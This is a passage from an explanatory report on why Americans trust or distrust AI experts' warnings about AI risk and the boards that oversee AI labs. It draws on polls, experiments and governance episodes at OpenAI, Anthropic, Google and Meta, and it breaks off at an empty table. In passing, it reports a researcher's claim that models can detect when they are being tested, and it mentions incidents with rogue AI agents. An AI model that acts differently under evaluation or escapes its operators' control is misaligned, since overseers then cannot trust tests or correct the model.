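The five causes also overlap. A Cumbrian farmer who answered the SciPop Scale after 1986 might have agreed with all four of its beliefs: that ordinary people are honest, that scientists look after their own interests, that the people should influence scientists' work, and that common sense is a better guide than scientific studies. He would then have scored high for populism because of his experience with government scientists. Researchers who measured populism but not experience would attribute the effect of both to populism.

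A survey can also miss a cause that affects everyone equally. If suspicion of industry lowered every American's trust in company scientists by the same amount, it would not help explain why some Americans trust these scientists less than others do.

Experiments avoid most of these problems, but their results cannot be compared with one another. Changing the proposed remedy shifted Republicans' acceptance of a climate forecast by 33 points, and changing an adviser's employer shifted people's choice of adviser by 9 points. These figures do not show that solution aversion is more than three times as powerful as distrust of experts' motives, because the experiments measured different outcomes and the size of a tax cannot be measured in the same units as an employer's reputation.

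A fairer comparison would use the same warning from one invented AI safety researcher and vary her employer, proposed remedy, politics and forecasting record in one experiment. Researchers could then see which change reduces trust in her most, at least for the versions tested. They still couldn't compare the effect of populism this way, because they can measure a person's populism but cannot assign it. Nor could they include an experience like the Cumbrian farmers', which took years to form and can't be reproduced in a questionnaire.

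## How do expert warnings and disagreements about AI risk affect trust?

Many Americans believe that AI is dangerous but distrust the people in the industry who tell them so. By contrast, people who distrust climate scientists tend to doubt that global warming is dangerous, and people who distrust vaccine experts tend to ignore their advice.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 47 per cent held both views. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would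 be bad. But 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Many people therefore agree with the companies' call for a slowdown but give the companies little credit for it.

One reason may be that people did not learn to worry about AI from the companies, so they can worry without trusting AI researchers. The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. When he talked about losing control of AI, he brought up the film *The Terminator*.

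Party loyalty also gives people less reason to deny the danger of AI than that of climate change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 US adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Their views of AI did not closely follow age or party.

### AI experts are more hopeful than the public

People can also distrust AI experts and fear AI because they think the experts are too optimistic. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew Research Center surveyed the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October.

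| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

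On some questions, the experts were more pessimistic than the public. They were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. Majorities of both groups worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

These experts do not represent AI safety researchers. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 people who had presented or published at one or more of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences included large scientific meetings, two on ethics and fairness, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York, but none had AI safety in its name. About 13 per cent of those emailed completed the survey, and Pew did not weight their answers. It also received too few answers from experts at non-profits and in government, where many safety researchers work, to report their views separately.

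The experts surveyed were also divided. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies, so the claim that experts trust the industry describes only those who work in it.

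In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 AI scientists from around the world and 396 registered US voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). Respondents rated 18 possible harms, from discrimination to human extinction, on how likely each was within a decade or two and how much damage it would do.

Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the scientists did, and the two groups differed mostly on the damage. If the published coefficients are on a log-odds scale, as is usual for this kind of model, voters would give about a 58 per cent chance to a harm that the scientists thought 50 per cent likely, and an impact rating of about 66 out of 100 to a harm that the scientists rated at 50. Both groups thought that catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were less likely than economic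 or ethical harms but would do more damage.

Voters also wanted slower development than the scientists did. But about 26 per cent of voters thought AI companies should manage most of the risk, compared with about 15 per cent of the scientists. The scientists were less worried about AI but also less willing to let the companies manage the risk, so people who are more optimistic about the technology don't always trust its makers more.

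The study's samples are weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered $50 each to 8,000 researchers who had published machine learning papers, but only about 1.5 per cent completed the survey. Those who replied may have been unusually worried or unusually relaxed. The study also cannot show whether the scientists or the voters are right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists may be complacent about risks they help to create, or the voters may be alarmed by vivid topics such as terrorism.

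These surveys help explain the pattern in the polls. Trusting the typical expert means worrying more about climate change, but it may mean worrying less about AI if the typical expert resembles the ones Pew surveyed. An American who takes "AI scientists" to mean people selling AI may distrust them for being too optimistic. Safety researchers who warn of disaster face a different difficulty, because many work for the companies selling AI.

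### Report, marketing or lobbying?

When a company that builds AI warns that AI could kill everyone, listeners can take the warning as sincere, as marketing, or as an attempt to get favourable rules. The company would behave differently in each case, so outsiders can look for evidence in what it does.

If people at an AI company sincerely believe their public warnings, they should sound at least as worried in private. The company should also sometimes lose money because of those beliefs, for example by holding back a product when a rival is about to release one. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press but express fear privately. If he is right, their public warnings are milder than their real opinions. This is only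 one man's account, and internal messages made public by a court would be stronger evidence.

If the warnings are marketing, they should emphasise the product's power, become more frequent around launches and share sales, and fade once they start to put customers off. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), sceptics see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that September, which fits this reading. A company's admission that it cannot control what it plans to build fits less well, because customers want a powerful product that works as intended.

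David Sacks accused Anthropic of using warnings about AI to lobby for favourable rules. A company doing this would likely tie its warnings to specific proposals that burden its rivals more than itself, and say less about the danger when a proposed rule would mainly bind the company. The best evidence for his accusation would be a case in which Anthropic changed its account of the danger to suit the rule it wanted.

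An AI company's warnings about risk can be both sincere and self-serving. A researcher may be frightened and say so, while the marketing department welcomes the quotation. Lobbyists may then use the researcher's fear to argue for a rule the company already wanted. Proving that the lobbyists are self-interested would not show that the researcher is insincere.

Pollsters seem not to have asked Americans which reading they believe. The nearest question, reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), was why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities of the 2,064 US adults surveyed in May 2026 thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine or make tasks simpler. People who think companies promote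 AI to gain power may suspect the same motive when those companies warn about it, but the survey covered only promotion.

### The 2023 statement and the warnings of September 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the best-known collective warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, also signed.

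Signing the sentence required little of the executives, since it proposed no law and did not commit anybody to slow down. Their companies went on building more powerful systems. Executives could have signed because they were sincere, because they wanted attention for their products, or because they hoped to influence future regulation.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The two groups differ in too many ways to tell what explains the gap. The 70 per cent figure measures concern about AI, not trust in the people who signed, because a voter could agree with the sentence and still think the executives who signed it were hypocrites.

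The warnings of September 2026 were more specific and came from less senior people. When Coxon resigned on 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. That made him an AI scientist who worked on making models more capable, not a safety researcher in this field's sense of the term.

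Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, replied to Coxon in public. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. His reply is hard to read as an advertisement. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that current models were not an extinction threat and that Anthropic was trying its best, but also that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

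Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower development of the most advanced models, and his proposals included placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) presents the essay as a response to the warnings from Anthropic's staff and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself.

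A call for everyone to slow down together is ambiguous, because it could come from someone who fears both AI and losing to a less careful rival, or from someone who is ahead and wants to keep the lead. Coxon described Anthropic in the first way, as a company that understands the stakes but believes no one else will act responsibly. The essay would be much better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic slowed down while its rivals did not. Fortune reports that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", so outsiders can at least compare what it does with that promise.

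Two months of public talk about extinction did not frighten investors away from Anthropic's record share sale that November. This fits the view that the warnings were marketing, but investors may instead have ignored the warnings or expected large profits despite them.

It is also unclear whether the September warnings made Americans more worried. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. A 3-point rise between polls of this size could easily be chance. If it was real, the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents may have contributed as much as Coxon did. None of these polls measured whether people trusted Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei more or less after hearing them.

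### What did Jacob Coxon give up?

A warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. Economists call such a warning a costly signal. It works when insincere speakers are much less willing to accept the loss than sincere ones.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company insider really believes AI is dangerous. If a public warning costs the speaker nothing, perhaps 90 per cent of believers would give one, as would 60 per cent of non-believers seeking attention or trying to make the product sound impressive. Hearing a warning should then raise the listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere to only 60 per cent. If the warning costs the speaker a fortune, perhaps 30 per cent of believers and 3 per cent of non-believers would still give it, and hearing it should raise the listener's confidence to 91 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate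 why a financial loss can make a speaker more convincing without adding anything to the argument.

By his own account, Coxon lost financially by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested and become his outright. The shares would have vested at about the time Anthropic went public. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

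Neither Coxon nor Mills put a value on the shares. A recent hire would normally have far fewer shares than a colleague who joined years earlier, and might receive only part of his grant at first. Coxon also gave up his salary and any later shares. But he was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at two leading laboratories, so he could probably have found another well-paid job.

Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so his position is less simple than some headlines suggested. He stands to lose money if his warning leads to a ban or a pause, and could gain if it persuades investors that AI is immensely powerful. Damaging Anthropic could also help OpenAI, but Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake.

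News reports made Coxon's sacrifice look more unusual than the evidence supports. Mills wrote that other researchers who resigned over safety had "presumably" left after their stock vested. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* presented this as fact, stating that most of them had cashed out first. The "3 years of working at the lab" in Fortune's headline included Coxon's time at OpenAI, and he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

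Coxon's loss of his shares is a good reason to trust his sincerity, but a much weaker reason to trust his judgment. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would under pressure. He also said that models can now detect when someone is testing them. An insider can observe these things, but extinction by the end of the decade is a forecast, and training models gives a researcher no direct way to observe it.

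Hubinger's case is almost the reverse. He has more relevant expertise, but he kept his job, so he made no obvious sacrifice by giving his warning. He may still have taken a risk, since few employers want a senior employee to say that they have no plan for their most dangerous product. If Anthropic tolerates such remarks, that is to its credit, but it also means that employees risk less by making them, which makes the remarks weaker evidence of sincerity.

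A 1966 experiment suggests that speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams presented people with arguments about the power of prosecutors. A convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger prosecutors than when he argued for weaker ones. By the same logic, a distrusted AI company could persuade people that AI is dangerous, as long as they see the warning as against its interest.

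### Concern and trust in experiments

Most experiments on AI warnings have measured concern about AI, while most experiments on trust in the speaker have dealt with other topics. It is therefore easy to overstate what either kind shows about trust in AI experts.

In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI does now. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people headlines about catastrophic risks and others headlines about immediate harms or benefits.

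The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about politicians and funders, who do have fixed amounts of time and money. A headline could also make someone more worried while making them think less of the person quoted in it.

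There is less evidence about who should deliver a warning. No published study seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning from a professor, a company's safety researcher and a chief executive. In the experiment by Sonmez and colleagues, Americans preferred university scientists to government scientists as advisers, which suggests that people would trust the professor most. But the respondents were choosing an adviser, not responding to a warning. An industry scientist who says her employer's product is dangerous might lose trust because of where she works, or gain it because she seems to be speaking against her own interest.

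Visible disagreement among experts generally doesn't help their credibility. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020). Telling people that scientists disagreed tended to have negative effects, for example on how credible they found the science, while giving them a margin of error or a range tended to have no effect or a positive one. Audiences seem to accept imprecise measurements more readily than disagreement among qualified people.

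The experiments were mainly about subjects such as health and the environment, and disagreement about AI may affect people's concern differently. A reader who sees experts disagree about whether a chemical is harmful can decide to wait for a better study, but one who sees them disagree about whether AI will kill everyone has learned that some qualified people think it might. Disagreement could therefore lower trust in AI experts as a group while leaving people as worried as before, or more so. That would fit the polls, but so would the simpler explanation that people distrust the industry for other reasons.

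The effect on trust probably also depends on what the experts disagree about. Two researchers who give different odds of disaster are disagreeing about evidence, but when one side calls the other's warning a marketing stunt, it is questioning the other's honesty. A listener who cannot judge the evidence may remember only the accusation.

### Probabilities and missed forecasts

Hubinger gave a number, whereas Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. "Could" is compatible with a chance of 1 per cent or 60 per cent. Listeners therefore learn more about what the speaker thinks from a number, though it also gives critics a specific claim to attack.

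The best evidence on whether stating uncertainty damages trust comes from *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Others read the same figure with a numerical range or a statement that it might be higher or lower.

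People noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust in the numbers and in the source only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words. On this evidence, experts who give a range risk losing little trust, and they are probably better off using numbers than saying vaguely that nobody can be sure.

However, the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues did not test numbers like Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" probability of extinction. Statisticians measure unemployment repeatedly, and the range around their figure reflects known errors in a survey. No comparable data exist on whether people survive superintelligent AI. Hubinger's number expresses how strongly he believes something, and two equally careful researchers could give very different figures. Listeners might find such a number candid, or might think it falsely precise.

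The same probability may also raise some people's concern and lower others'. Blaze Media reports on a poll that Politico and the research firm Public First conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026. In it, 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Someone who thinks doom is almost certain should find "more than 10 per cent" mildly reassuring, while someone who had never considered the risk may be horrified.

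Forecasts with dates also put the speaker's credibility at risk. According to International Business Times, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He also told WIRED that his colleagues expected the next year or two to be "crunch time for humanity". If 2027 ends quietly, many people will remember that first statement as a failed prediction, even though it was strictly a claim about what could happen.

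The higher the odds of catastrophe a forecaster gave, the more a period without one should lower trust in her. Suppose a novice has equal confidence in two researchers, one who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 0.1 per cent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the novice's confidence in the first researcher should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the first researcher had put the chance at 90 per cent, it should fall to about 9 per cent.

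Audiences may not easily forgive a speaker's mistakes, but some evidence suggests that they take the speaker's confidence into account. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge witnesses in mock trials. Participants at first found confident witnesses more credible. After an error came to light, they found a witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail more credible than one who had been certain of everything.

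This suggests that AI researchers can protect their credibility by saying when their confidence is low, even if a confident warning would get more attention at the time. But a witness's mistake is clear once someone finds it, whereas people may argue for years about whether AI was "out of control" by a given date. No one has yet tested how missed AI forecasts affect trust. An early chance to do so will come at the end of 2027, if pollsters have by then asked people how much they trust the researchers who made the forecasts.

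## Why have the bodies that govern AI labs gained or lost confidence?

Lab governance bodies have lost confidence for different reasons. Google's staff objected to who sat on its ethics council. OpenAI's staff and investors objected to how its board dismissed Sam Altman. Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust doubt it could win a dispute with the company's founders. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts and not on AI models, has explained itself much better, though over a narrow range of decisions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns insiders and specialists, because pollsters have hardly asked the public about any of these bodies.

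### Participation, process and results

Writing about the European Union in the 1990s, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons people accept a government's right to rule. A government has "input" legitimacy when the people affected have a say in who decides and what they decide, and "output" legitimacy when it solves problems its citizens care about. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the process in between and depends on whether the decision makers are competent, accountable, open about their reasons and willing to hear from those affected.

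Schmidt argued that participation and results can partly make up for each other. Most people have no say in what a central bank does, but they may accept its authority if prices stay stable. A good process can't make up for a lack of participation or for poor results. Secrecy or bias in the process can still ruin the benefit of both, because people who see it may turn against a body that has served them well.

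AI governance bodies are hard to judge by their results. If a board delays a model it considers dangerous and nothing terrible happens, outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or was unnecessary. Public confidence in these bodies therefore depends more on who takes part and how they decide than confidence in a central bank does.

### Google's council of eight

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year, consider hard questions such as facial recognition, and publish a summary of its discussions. It could advise Google but could not stop a product.

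Five of the eight members were academics: the economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the computer scientists De Kai and Joanna Bryson, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a start-up working in energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

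By 1 April, almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry had signed a letter opposing the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). They objected mainly to James, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Acquisti withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, and Walker wrote that it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

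Google's council failed over who was on it, before it could be judged on anything else. Google (2019) said it wanted a diverse set of perspectives, and there was a case for including a conservative, since conservatives are among the Americans most likely to trust nobody on AI safety. But many of the people who would have had to work with the council found it unacceptable because of the conservative Google chose.

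Google was badly placed to settle such a dispute because it had picked all eight members itself and had to defend each choice. If outside organisations had nominated the members, Google could at least have pointed to a nomination rule. The protesters might still have objected, but they would have had to challenge that rule as well as Google.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had far more power than Google's council. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's directors stayed in control. Their duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

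On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The board's public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no board seat, and it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

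Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had lost trust in him and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the board had a serious reason for the dismissal but did not share it with the people whose support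 it needed.

Bad process explains much of this failure. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and their one-line explanation gave the staff no reason to side with them. A better explanation might not have saved the board, however, because employees who expected to sell shares had a strong reason to want Altman back whatever he had done.

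The episode could also reduce confidence for opposite reasons. An employee might conclude that the directors were reckless and want a more cautious board. An outsider who worries about AI might conclude that staff and investors can overturn any board that gets in their way, and want one that is harder to remove. Both would answer no if a pollster asked whether they trusted OpenAI's board.

### The attorneys general and the safety committee

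In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control.

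OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

The attorneys general attached conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but can only observe the company's.

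OpenAI's safety committee has improved considerably since May 2024, when it was set up with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made Kolter chair. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has relevant expertise because he studies how AI systems fail. The other members then were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

The public also had a small part in the design through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials are the only people in these four cases who both shaped a governance body and answer to voters.

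Two reasons for doubt remain. Apart from Kolter, the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation was largely overseeing itself. The old board's power to dismiss the chief executive also looked strong until the board used it. The committee's power to halt a release will be easier to assess if outsiders learn that it has stopped one that executives badly wanted.

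### Who sits on Anthropic's Trust?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in 2026, Anthropic said they do this "in consultation with the company". So the company has some say in who oversees it, though it has not explained how much.

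Only one of the first five trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, who comes from global health, was still serving in October 2026. The other four were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist projects; and Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, but by August he had left the trust for his job at the company. Kahn lists four trustees, one short of the five the design calls for.

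Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are meant to have expertise. Since Christiano left in 2024, no trustee has been known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog about AI and thinks its dangers are severe, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

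His description seems accurate, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the Trust is for. Trustees mainly choose and advise directors, which requires independence and good judgement, and they can ask specialists about the technology. The change may even raise confidence among people who see AI safety as an effective altruist clique, since a central banker and an astrophysicist are less likely to be seen as part of it. But if management tells them that a model is safe, the trustees may not know which questions to ask.

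### What the Trust can do, and what outsiders can't see

In its prospectus, Anthropic says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The exception is the fourth of the Trust's four directors, who could break a tie on the seven-member board. To appoint or remove that director, the Trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Other shareholders elect the remaining three directors, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of that vote, according to the Associated Press. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the agency that if the trustees disagree with the board, "they may not be able to remove a majority".

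According to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's formal control of the board has therefore helped Amodei get a seat from which she can help block the Trust's choice of the deciding director.

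Even before the listing, the Trust's majority was fragile. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now held a majority. But according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the web forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats was empty by 7 October 2026. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive breaking ties.

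Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, because their special voting share will then lapse. Until then, the Trust has the least power over the founders, the people it is most likely to disagree with.

Critics have complained for years about the secrecy surrounding Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust described its special shares. Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but neither the company nor the lawyers made clear how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out this omission. As late as October 2026, loops could only presume that the trust agreement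 let shareholders dissolve the Trust, because the agreement was not public.

After Anthropic's listing, NPR could report that dissolving the Trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. The disclosure made Anthropic more open, but it also allowed critics to make a more precise complaint.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence of the override. It called the Trust an experiment, said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example to others, and argued that people rarely get such a design right first time. A trust that nobody could change might leave a few mistaken trustees in charge of a very powerful company. But the override also lets founders undo the Trust because they dislike its decision, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they acted for that reason or to fix a faulty design.

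The public also can't see what Anthropic's trustees do. The company says they advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially those involving risk, but there is no public record of that advice or of whether management followed it. Gadinis told the Associated Press that a publicly traded company will have to answer many more questions. He is probably right, though investors will mostly ask about things that affect the share price.

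### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company pledged to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promises to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

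Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that careless developers would set the pace if only the careful ones paused. Chris Painter of METR, an independent evaluator, supported more transparent reporting but worried that, without a fixed point at which Anthropic must stop, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

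Kaplan may be right about the effect of a lone pause, but the change still damages Anthropic's claim to trust. A promise to stop is most useful to outsiders when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. To its credit, the company announced the change openly and did not wait until it had broken the pledge.

The rewrite also shows the limits of the Trust's power. Under the previous version of the policy, the board had to consult the Trust before making changes but did not need its agreement. The trustees may have supported the rewrite, or argued against it and lost.

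Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made what sounds like a stronger promise. On the day of the listing, he said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure", according to NPR. He made no exception for competitors. About three weeks earlier, however, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus and taken it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. If the speech and the written documents conflict, directors will probably follow the documents, so a careful outsider should give those more weight.

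### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a useful comparison because outsiders can read its decisions. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to hear appeals over posts that the company had removed or left up. The company chose the four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members. The first 20 members took their seats in May 2020. Meta funds the board through a separate trust so that it can't easily withhold money after a ruling it dislikes. Under the board's charter, Meta must follow rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it doesn't have to follow policy recommendations.

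The Oversight Board published its first five rulings in January 2021 and overruled Facebook in four of them. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the suspension was indefinite, a penalty not in Facebook's rules. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook settled on a two-year suspension. A Trump supporter could read the board's reasons, including the points on which a minority of members disagreed, and know what he was objecting to, whereas OpenAI's employees had only one vague phrase to explain their own board's decision.

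Meta's Oversight Board has a good process but little influence over the company's larger choices. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, point out that the board contains many lawyers and judges, has interpreted its own powers narrowly and cannot set policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticised the company for acting hastily, but only in April, when the changes were already in force. An AI company could set up a similar body that explained each release decision in detail, while executives alone decided how fast to build the next model.

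AI governance bodies would also find it harder to publish their reasons than the Oversight Board does, since the Board can describe an offensive post without much risk. A committee that blocks a model because it can help someone make a weapon can't publish the evidence in full.

### Do people prefer experts to decide?

Pan and colleagues also ran the most relevant experiment on whether people accept decisions by expert bodies. They recruited US Facebook users through an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed 93 people's answers. Each participant saw four real posts on divisive subjects such as vaccination or electoral fraud, each with an invented decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users.

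Participants rated each process on five questions: how satisfied they were with its handling of the case, how trustworthy it was, how fair it was, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The combined score could vary by 20 points. At the end, participants named the processes they found most and least trustworthy and impartial.

| Process | Legitimacy score, compared with the average | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial |
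|---|---|---|---|---|
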